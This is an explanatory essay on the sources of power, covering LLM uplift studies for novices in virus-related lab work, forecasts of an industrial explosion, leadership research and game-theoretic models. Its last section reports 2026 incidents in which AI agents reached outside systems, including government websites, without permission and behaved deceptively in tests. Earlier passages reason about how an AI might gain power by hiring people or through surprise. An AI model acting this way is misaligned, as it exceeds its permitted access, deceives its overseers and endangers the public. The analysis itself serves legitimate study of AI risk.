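Even willing people may not have the necessary skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models (LLMs) could make up for this. The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and did not have the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

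Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

On the study's main measure, completing all three core tasks, 4 of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of their users succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Model users also got further on average, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

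Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, though the estimated probability that they help is 86%.

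The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on completing the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. Nearly all the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

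The models made a much clearer difference to biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure exactly how difficult manual work is. But other evidence suggests that practical skill was an obstacle. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold an instrument.

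The trial also let participants decide when to ask for help, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues didn't test an AI system that directs people to do physical work. Such a system would benefit from watching through a camera and correcting each mistake as it happened, and it could choose experienced technicians instead of novices.

### Energy, matter and the speed of robot production

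In "Artificial General Intelligence" (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), Milton Mueller argues that fears of an all-powerful AI ignore physical limits. A computer needs energy and matter, and it can't get either just by thinking harder. To do without people, a system would need machines to carry out its decisions and a power supply that those machines could maintain.

This is a strong argument that a system couldn't take over the world simply by thinking, or kill everyone early on and keep running, since its power stations would soon stop. The argument is much weaker for a system that keeps people working for it, because people already build data centres and repair power lines for pay. It also doesn't rule out a system that doesn't care about its own survival. Releasing a pathogen might take a few hired technicians, whereas replacing the whole economy that supports a computer would take a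 vast number of machines.

AI could in principle replace human manual labor. People are physical objects that do manual work, so no law of physics forbids machines that do it too. There is much less evidence about whether the replacement would take five years or a century.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that it could be fast. Their note, which they call rough, starts with AI systems directing human workers through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could double individual workers' output, and that the better management it provides could triple that. Output might double again if people whose office jobs had disappeared moved into manual work. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round down to a tenfold increase. However, the gains may overlap. A well-managed firm is productive partly because it hires good workers and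 buys good equipment, and AI advice can't supply the equipment immediately.

In Davidson and Hadshar's next stage, robots build factories that build more robots. They note that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. At the IFR's 9% growth figure for 2025, doubling would take about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the stock could double in about a year. Robots would also become cheaper to make as production grew, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock.

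If that happens after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots in five years and three months. Continuing the pattern gives

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

for an infinite number of doublings. Since infinitely many robots are impossible, something has to stop the acceleration within six years, and the forecast depends heavily on what that is and when it happens. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the limit might be a doubling time of days or weeks, because fruit flies can multiply that fast. A fruit fly shows that small complex things can copy themselves quickly, but it tells us little about how fast anyone could build a steelworks.

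They also doubt that raw materials will be the limit, since economies have always found substitutes or dug deeper when something ran short. That history is good evidence that growth can continue, but it gives little support for a doubling every year, because a new mine may take more than a decade to open.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates a similar starting speed from data on American industry. His longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses tables of what 398 sectors buy from one another to calculate the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvests everything it makes. A single workshop illustrates the basic idea. Suppose 100 machines can build 80 more like themselves each year while 10 wear out. If the workshop keeps all the new machines and they start work as soon as they are ready, it doubles in size in about a year. If it sells half of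 them, doubling takes about 2.3 years.

Binder's yearly doubling is therefore a maximum under stated conditions, including the automation of all human labour. He acknowledges in *AI Industrial Takeoff* that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

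Economic data could show whether such an economy is getting closer. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes tracing a dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers and measuring how much goes to the owners of machines and other capital instead of to workers. If that share approached 100% for robots and everything used to make them, robots would be close to reproducing without human labour. Computer chips deserve particular attention. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that they would be the main bottleneck, and a factory that can make every other part of a robot still depends on its chip suppliers.

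## A head of state and an ordinary person of equal ability

An AI system without a body may have to pay or persuade people to do physical work that a head of state can often get done by signing an order. To see where that advantage comes from, suppose that two women of equal ability, one the president of a country and the other in an ordinary job, read the same published crop reports. Both conclude that the next harvest will fail and that the country should double its grain reserve before winter. They are equally right, and they write the same plan.

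### What the office adds

The president can order a purchase by writing "buy two million tonnes" and signing it, but if the ordinary woman does the same, nobody will buy anything. The philosopher John Searle explained this kind of difference in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) with the idea of a *status function*, which a person or object can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A banknote, for example, works only because people accept it as money, whereas a screwdriver works because of its shape. Searle's formula is "X counts as Y in context C". Here X is a woman writing her name, Y is the president approving a purchase, and C includes the constitution, the election result and the fact that her term hasn't ended. Once she leaves office, her signature will no longer count as approval.

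Searle adds that a status brings rights and duties. Officials therefore have a reason to buy the grain even if they dislike the president or disagree with her about the harvest. Her authority depends on people accepting her status, and the ordinary woman can't get it just by reasoning better.

The order also needs people who know how to carry it out. The agriculture ministry already has buyers, lawyers and warehouse managers, so the president doesn't need to know which silos are dry. The ordinary woman would have to recruit and pay these people herself, and winter would probably arrive before she had hired them all. Her savings might buy a few hundred sacks of rice, whereas the president can draw on public money. The president can also send police to guard the warehouses. She may not have to use force at all, because traders who know that she could use it have a reason to obey the law.

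Some of the head of state's advantage is information. Grain companies may have to report their stocks to the government confidentially, and diplomats may hear that a neighbouring country is about to ban exports. But people who depend on a leader have reasons to mislead her. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports while millions starved. An ordinary person who could walk through a village might have known more about the harvest than the government did.

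The president also gets more attention. If she gives a speech about grain, it will lead the evening news, while the ordinary woman's post about grain may reach forty friends. Attention can backfire, since one careless sentence from the president could start panic buying.

Her last advantage is that people already use her office to coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who need to act together look for an obvious option that each expects the others to choose. Suppose a railway company gains 10 by sending its wagons to the ports if the ports have opened extra docks, and loses 5 if they haven't. It should send them if it thinks the chance that the docks are open is more than one in three. If the president announces a plan for the railway and the ports to do both, that chance might rise to 90%, while the same announcement from the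 ordinary woman would leave it close to zero. The ports make a similar calculation about the railway, so both follow the president's plan because each expects the other to.

### Why people comply

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted the reasons why one person complies with another into five bases of power. Raven added a sixth, informational power, in 1965. The list helps to separate what belongs to the president from what belongs to her office, if we compare her last day in the job with the day after:

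| Base of power | Why others comply | Last day in office | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | They fear punishment | She can dismiss officials and command the army | She can threaten to sue |
| Reward | They hope for a benefit | She offers jobs, contracts and honours | She offers her own money and favours |
| Legitimate | They accept her right to decide | Her signature makes law | Her signature binds only herself |
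| Expert | They believe she knows best | She has her experience and a large staff | She has her experience |
| Referent | They admire her or identify with her | She has loyal supporters | She still has most of them |
| Informational | Her facts or arguments convince them | She can publish government reports | She can use what she remembers and may lawfully repeat |

A head of state who leaves office loses almost all of her coercive, reward and legitimate power overnight, though her mind is the same. Any coercive or reward power she keeps would be hard to use, because both work best when somebody checks whether people have complied, and the inspectors work for the government.

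Expert and referent power belong more to the person, but the office affects them too. Expert power depends on what other people believe about someone's knowledge, so a president may get credit for understanding a subject that her advisers have just explained to her. The ordinary woman may understand it equally well without anyone knowing. French and Raven's list also leaves out much of what an office adds, because it covers why one person complies with another but not how the work of thousands of people is coordinated.

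Some real handovers are almost as sudden as the table suggests. On 20 January 2021, Donald Trump flew to Florida before his term ended, accompanied by an officer carrying the briefcase a president uses to order a nuclear strike. Trump's codes expired at noon, when Joe Biden became president.

Leaders don't always lose their power on the day they leave office. People may start ignoring a president months before she leaves, and if she resigns because her party has abandoned her, she has already lost much of her power. A leader can also keep power after giving up every office. Deng Xiaoping had left his last official posts by 1990, but in 1992 he toured southern China and revived market reforms. Party officials still listened to him because of his record and the many allies he had promoted. His power in those years came from his embedding, and most of it wouldn't have passed to an equally clever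 stranger.

### Command and persuasion

Even a serving president can't get everything done by giving orders. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that "presidential power is the power to persuade". He quoted Truman, who predicted that his successor, the general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit at the president's desk and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

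Neustadt accepted that people carry out some presidential orders without needing to be persuaded, as when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. He thought such orders had five things in common. Everyone could see that the president himself had spoken, his words were clear, and the public knew about them. The people who received the order controlled everything they needed to carry it out, and they didn't doubt his right to give it. Many decisions don't meet all five conditions. In the grain example, the ministry can't double the reserve if the legislature hasn't voted the money.

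Neustadt used "persuasion" mostly to mean bargaining. A president can offer or withhold things legislators want, such as roads in their districts, support at the next election and her signature on their bills. Her reputation for getting her way also makes people more careful about opposing her. The ordinary woman can argue for the grain reserve just as skillfully, but she has nothing to trade. Skill at persuasion is therefore far more useful to someone who already has a strong position.

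Later political scientists thought Neustadt had underestimated the power of command. In *Power without Persuasion* (2003), William Howell argued that American presidents often change policy alone and leave Congress and the courts to react. Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948 without waiting for Congress. But the order also supports Neustadt's view, because officials can hold up a president by complying slowly as well as by refusing outright. The army didn't disband its last all-Black unit until 1954.

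### Whether it matters who holds the office

The day-before-and-after test follows one person through a change of position, so it can't show how much the person matters. To find that out, a researcher needs to compare different people in the same office. Comparing the economy under successive leaders doesn't isolate the leader's effect, because the economy also affects who stays in power. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are less likely when growth is high.

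Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Such deaths don't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of the change in leader is close to random. They excluded assassinations, since political or economic trouble might have caused them. Their records covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 77 deaths from illness or accidents. They could use 57 of these, which had enough data on growth and were far enough in time from another leader's death.

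For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Some of the dead leaders had been good for growth and others bad, so the changes averaged almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. Their statistic, J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It came to 1.312, which means that the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. They then estimated the effect of a leader with

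θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here θ (theta) is the change in yearly growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better, σ (sigma) is the normal variation in yearly growth, and T is the number of years on each side. With σ at about 6 percentage points and T at 5, θ is about 1.5 percentage points. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after ten years. The formula assumes that a leader and her successor are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect of a leader is larger.

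Almost all of the effect came from autocracies:

| | Deaths | J | Estimated effect on yearly growth | Probability of such a result by chance (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 57 | 1.312 | 1.5 points | 6% and 2% |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.621 | 2.1 points | 2% and 4% |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.000 | None detected | 46% and 11% |

Among autocrats, the effect was clearest in the nine cases where the country had no political parties, and Jones and Olken found no effect in the 15 cases where it had them. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the idea that a leader's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can stop her. It also fits the model in which planning ability is more useful to an agent with more options. Jones and Olken also repeated their main test with false dates five and six years before the real deaths, and found nothing unusual.

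The result for democracies doesn't prove that elected leaders are interchangeable. With only 22 deaths, the test could easily miss a modest effect. A prime minister's successor often comes from the same party and continues the same policies, and Jones and Olken acknowledge that their method can't detect a leader's influence if the successor is very similar. A leader could also transform the courts or the schools without changing economic growth much within five years.

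Jones and Olken use "leader quality" for anything about a leader that makes growth faster or slower, including goals and beliefs, so a "better leader" here is not necessarily a more intelligent one. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards. The obvious explanation is that Deng believed in markets and Mao didn't, which doesn't require Deng to have been more intelligent. Mao presumably didn't intend the slow growth either, so by Russell's definition it would not count as evidence of his power. The study shows that autocrats have large effects on their countries, but not that these are the effects they want.

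Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, and found a statistically significant contribution for only a few. Growth varies so much for other reasons that it is hard to tell a skilful leader from a lucky one.

### How able powerful people are

The example assumes that the two women are equally able. Real leaders might still be much more able than the people they lead, and Sweden has unusually good evidence on this. For decades, its army tested almost every young man, usually at 18, and gave him a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Those who became leaders took the test long before they gained power, so high office can't have improved their scores.

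Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. On average, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84 above. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those scores are about 110 and 113. The gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70% as large as the gap between elected politicians and the whole population, so a privileged upbringing can't explain most of their advantage.

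Swedish voters and parties therefore select for ability, but several other professions select for it more strongly. Doctors had the highest scores in the comparison, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. Among politicians, those with more power can even have lower average scores. Dal Bó and colleagues report that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Members of parliament nevertheless have the higher average score.

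This evidence comes from one country, includes test scores only for men, and doesn't measure heads of state directly. The top 4% of the population all get the highest score, 9, so the test can't distinguish a very clever politician from an exceptional one.

The pattern is similar among business leaders. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the army's records on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of the population. He was taller than 74% and did better than 92% on the army psychologists' assessment of traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. When they combined the three measures, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive,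 he ranked in the top 5%.

The weights were 58% for the psychologists' assessment, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. These results are some evidence against Patel's suggestion that extreme power might correlate less with intelligence than with height, at least if running a large company counts as extreme power. But he was right that other qualities can matter more than performance on abstract problems.

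Adams and colleagues found that men in lower managerial jobs with a better combination of traits outnumbered chief executives of large companies by more than 100 to one. They conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, because 31% of the large-company chief executives had scored 6 or lower, as had 75% of the population. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower than other chief executives. For an heir, being born into the family that owns the company can make up for a lower score.

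Chief executives differ from everyone else much more in pay than in ability. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9% of the population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the pay premium. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that, among about 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

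Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success, according to Fortune (2023). But the study didn't measure luck, and the University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the researchers works, acknowledged that the analysis covered only cognitive skills. Top earners might differ from other well-paid men in ambition or emotional stability, and Adams and colleagues' results suggest that these traits matter.

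The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden or to the way Keuschnigg and colleagues used its data. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish army tests and found no plateau. Instead, the link between ability and earnings became stronger near the top. The Finnish wage data don't show differences among the very highest earners, but that would tend to weaken the link, not create one. Terviö couldn't explain why the two countries differed. Even so, the average cognitive score of the top 1% of Finnish earners was only at the 80th percentile, and most of the one in five men who scored higher were not in the top 1%.

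Army tests also leave out some abilities that matter in politics, such as guessing what a rival will do next. These are cognitive abilities too, so a broader test of intelligence might show a closer link with power. The psychologists' interview may have measured some of them, but it mixed them with traits, such as persistence, that aren't usually counted as intelligence. Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly power correlates with all cognitive abilities combined.

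### Why the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent

A real link between ability and power still leaves the people at the top of one scale far from the top of the other. Suppose we rank everyone by power and spread the ranks over a bell curve, as IQ does with test results. Suppose also that power and ability have a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. The best prediction of a person's ability is then

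expected ability = 0.3 × power

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. Someone 5 standard deviations up in power, a position that about one person in 3.5 million reaches, would on average be 1.5 up in ability, which is an IQ of about 122. Individuals would vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 14 IQ points:

| | Everyone | People 5 standard deviations up in power |
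|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 100 | 122 |
| Share above 145 | 0.13% | 6% |
| Share below 70 | 2.3% | 0.01% |

The very powerful would be more than 40 times as likely as other people to have an IQ above 145, but 94% of them wouldn't have one that high. Conversely, someone 5 standard deviations above the mean in ability would on average be 1.5 above the mean in power. That is more power than 93% of people have, but far too little to run a country.

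A head of state and an ordinary person can be equally able because power also depends on ambition, wealth, contacts, party loyalty, luck and other factors. A person can become head of state by having a lot of most of these, and the person with the best combination is very unlikely to have the most of any single one, including ability.

The data on Swedish chief executives roughly fit the illustrative figure. The median large-company chief executive was about 3.1 standard deviations above average in income and 0.95 above average in cognitive ability, a ratio of 0.31. This is only a rough check, because income isn't the same as power and the relationship may not be linear. The Swedish and Finnish results for top earners conflict on whether it is linear.

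A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's essay objected, "Could someone with 70 IQ become president?" They almost certainly couldn't, which is consistent with the table. If the correlation between IQ and power were only 0.3, about one in 8,000 very powerful people would have an IQ below 70, and the world has only about 2,300 people that powerful. The lack of such presidents is therefore what we should expect even if the correlation is weak, so it doesn't show that the correlation is strong.

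Ability could even be a strict requirement for power without being what distinguishes the powerful from other people. Suppose a president had to have an IQ of at least 115. In a country of 50 million adults, about 8 million would still qualify. Narrowing 50 million people to one takes almost 26 halvings, and the IQ requirement accounts for fewer than three. Wealth, ambition, party support, timing and luck must account for the rest.

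The same commenter asked whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with 10 more IQ points. He might, even if ability and power are only weakly correlated across the population, because that correlation reflects who gets into office and doesn't measure how much extra ability would help someone already there.

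## How other agents' responses limit or create power

A president who could have doubled the grain reserve last year may be unable to this year because the railway workers are on strike. She has the same mind, office and budget, but less power. Her power depends on whether other people obey, resist, copy, bargain or join forces, so nobody can assess it by examining her alone.

### When 49 votes are worth no more than one

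Suppose a parliament has three parties, A with 50 seats, B with 49 and C with 1, and a law needs 51 votes. B looks almost as strong as A and far stronger than C. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to check. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time. The party that brings the total to at least 51 is *pivotal*, because it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A party's score on the Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal:

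| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A scores 4/6, and B and C score 1/6 each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C has with a single vote, because A can pass a law with either of them, while B and C together are one vote short.

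B's power can also change without B gaining or losing a seat. If C takes one seat from A, the parties have 49, 49 and 2. Any two of them can then pass a law, so each scores 1/3 and B's power has doubled. If A takes C's only seat instead, A has 51 and can pass laws alone, so B's score falls to 0.

The index treats every order as equally likely, which is unrealistic when parties have opinions. If A and C refused to work together, A would need B for every law, and B could demand a lot in return. B and C could also agree always to vote together. Parliament would then have two blocs of 50, neither able to pass anything without the other, and the pair's combined score would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The Banzhaf index ignores order and counts how often a party's departure would make a winning coalition lose. It gives A 60% and also scores B and C equally, at 20% each.

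### The chance of winning a contest

Economists often use a simple formula, associated with Gordon Tullock, for contests such as lawsuits, election campaigns and wars:

chance of winning = x / (x + y)

Here x is one side's effective effort, meaning its resources multiplied by how effectively it uses them, and y is the same for its opponent. If both sides become twice as effective, the first side's chance is 2x / (2x + 2y), the same as before. A technology that helps everyone equally therefore doesn't change either side's chance of winning. It may still leave everyone better off, since two countries that improve at medical research will both have better medicines. The formula only covers goals that one side can achieve at the other's expense.

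Now suppose one side is ten times as effective as its opponent but has 1 unit of resources to the opponent's 1,000. Then x is 10 and y is 1,000, so the first side wins about 1% of the time. It would need to be a thousand times as effective to have an even chance. This gives some reason to doubt that a single very capable AI system could defeat everyone else, at least while it has few resources.

The result depends heavily on the formula, though. A more general version raises both efforts to a power m, which determines how much an advantage in effort matters:

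chance of winning = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The smaller side's chance of winning falls from 1% to 0.01% if m is 2, and rises to 39% if m is 0.1, where luck matters much more. Nobody has good data for choosing m in a contest between people and a much more intelligent system.

The formula also assumes that both sides use everything they have, which is false if one is caught by surprise. If the larger side has only 1% of its resources ready when attacked, the smaller side has an even chance of winning the first round. It then has to win outright before the larger side can use the rest. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 but still lost the war, partly because American factories could build far more ships and aircraft.

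A single breakthrough can also make the formula misleading. If a dozen mathematicians found a quick way to break the encryption that banks use, they wouldn't need to match the banks' budgets. Their success would depend mainly on finding the method before the banks changed their encryption, and total resources might have little effect on that.

### Coalitions, threats and bargaining

States often respond to a powerful rival by allying against it, which international relations scholars call *balancing*. Suppose one state has 40 units of effective effort and three others have 20 each. By the simple formula, a smaller state that fights the largest alone has a one in three chance of winning. If all three fight it together, their chance is 60%. Becoming stronger can therefore leave a state worse off if it frightens the others into an alliance.

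Balancing is unreliable because each state would prefer the others to do the fighting. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, then went to war with him the next year and was crushed at Jena. Prussia, Austria, Russia and Sweden finally defeated him together at Leipzig in 1813. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats more than against power, which helps explain why most of western Europe allied with the United States after 1945, when it was the strongest country in the world. William Wohlforth added that a state can be so far ahead that no alliance could match it. Balancing therefore works only if the other states notice the danger early enough, agree about it, and are still strong enough together to resist it.

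*Deterrence* can protect a weak agent even if it would lose a fight. If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack but lose 100 if the victim retaliated, the attack is not worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is above 10%. Britain has at most a few hundred nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands, but Britain can probably still deter a Russian nuclear attack because a few warheads would do more damage than Russia's leaders would accept. Deterrence fails if the attacker doesn't know about the threat, doesn't believe it or expects to remain anonymous, which is often easier in a cyberattack than in an invasion. It also fails if the attacker has nothing to lose, so a threat to switch off an AI system might deter the company that earns money from it but not the system itself.

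In bargaining, weakness can strengthen a negotiator, as Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would take as little as $16,000. They might expect to settle somewhere in between. But the buyer first makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who understands this can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

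The buyer gains by giving up options. In a fixed environment, losing an option never increases an agent's score on Turner and colleagues' POWER or Salge and colleagues' empowerment. Those measures can be inaccurate when other agents adjust to what someone can do.

Schelling's tactic works only if the seller learns of the bet before making a similar commitment of his own, because if both have bound themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale. The other side must also need an agreement, so the tactic is useless against someone who can take the house without one. But it does show that intelligence is not always an advantage in bargaining. Schelling noted that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as stubborn as someone who really is, and threats don't work on someone who can't understand them.

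### What imitation does to an advantage

Imitation can quickly remove an advantage. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship. Germany started building its own version the following year. The new design also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, so Germany had a smaller lead to close. An AI developer with a better method faces the same problem if rivals can steal it, or work it out once they know it exists.

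When people imitate one another's choices, they can also create power that has little to do with ability. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with a website where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds" and showed them how often previous visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

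Popularity was more unequal and harder to predict in the eight worlds. The best songs, as judged by the visitors who chose independently, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. People may be more careful about whom they vote for or work for than about which free song they download. But supporters, investors and customers also watch what others do, so two equally able people could end up with very different amounts of power because one had a lucky start.

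### Why people stop obeying together

Rulers depend on officials, soldiers and police who could refuse to cooperate. Someone who refuses alone may lose a job or go to prison, so most people first want to know what others will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind of decision in 1978, using a riot as his main example, and it applies equally well to deciding whether to obey an illegal order.

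Suppose 100 officials receive such an order. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99 others refuse. The first refusal leads to the second, the second to the third, and eventually nobody carries out the order. If the second official instead needs to see two refusals, the first still refuses, but the other 99 obey.

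If the ruler had questioned both groups privately beforehand, they would have given almost identical answers. So even someone who understood every official fairly well could be badly wrong about the outcome. The model also explains why rulers try to control the news during a crisis, since people can't respond to refusals they don't know about.

### South Korea's martial law of December 2024

When Yoon Suk Yeol, the president of South Korea, declared martial law in 2024, he had prepared for it. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that he had given key posts in the army, police and intelligence service to men from his old high school, and that plans for martial law existed by March. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and was blocking much of his programme. The crisis developed as follows, in Korean time:

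| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024, 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television, and a decree bans the activities of parliament and political parties |
| The next two and a half hours | Police block the entrances to the National Assembly, soldiers arrive by helicopter, and civilians gather to resist them |
| 4 December, 01:02 | All 190 lawmakers who have got inside vote to end martial law |
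| 04:30 | Yoon and his cabinet lift it |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, which suspends his powers |
| 3 January 2025 | His guards stop investigators from arresting him |
| 15 January | Investigators and police arrest him |
| 4 April | The Constitutional Court removes him from office by eight votes to none |

At one in the morning, Yoon was as intelligent as he had been at half past ten and was still president and commander-in-chief, but the people he needed were not doing what he wanted. The Assembly can demand an end to martial law with a majority of its 300 members, so he had to keep the number of lawmakers inside below 151. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), he telephoned the national police chief six times and ordered the army to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Some lawmakers climbed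 over the walls to get in, and the vote would have failed if the police had kept out 40 more.

The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had broadcast live on his way to parliament, warning that the army might arrest lawmakers and asking citizens to come to the Assembly (quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*). The broadcast had the effect that Granovetter's model would predict, because people who might have stayed at home alone could see that others were going.

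Many soldiers also avoided carrying out their orders without openly refusing. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of those sent to the National Election Commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, and a lawmaker credited them with preventing the removal of the commission's servers. Dahl measures power by how much an order changes what people do, and by that measure Yoon had little power over these soldiers. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) argues that disobedience in the lower ranks was crucial. The Constitutional Court similarly found that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

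An illegal order can still succeed. The court also found that soldiers at the election commission had confiscated the phones of staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. GIGA points out that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed, that the army was slow to mobilise, and that a "less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded. Yoon's guards kept protecting him for weeks after he had lost his powers. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support. Most Peruvians told pollsters they approved, and he stayed in power for eight more years. The two presidents gave similar orders, but the outcomes differed mainly because other people responded differently.

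In February 2026 a South Korean district court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. He has appealed, arguing that he declared martial law only to warn the opposition, while the special prosecutor has again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, making it final. That case concerned his failure to consult the cabinet properly, a falsified proclamation, and his use of guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He is also appealing a 30-year sentence for allegedly ordering drone flights to raise tensions with North Korea.

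### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 AI agents from at least two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, reached external computer systems without permission during tests or training. The best-known incident, in July, affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, the UK's AI Security Institute then reported that both developers' models had behaved deceptively and harmfully in its own tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached American government websites. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that this might happen.

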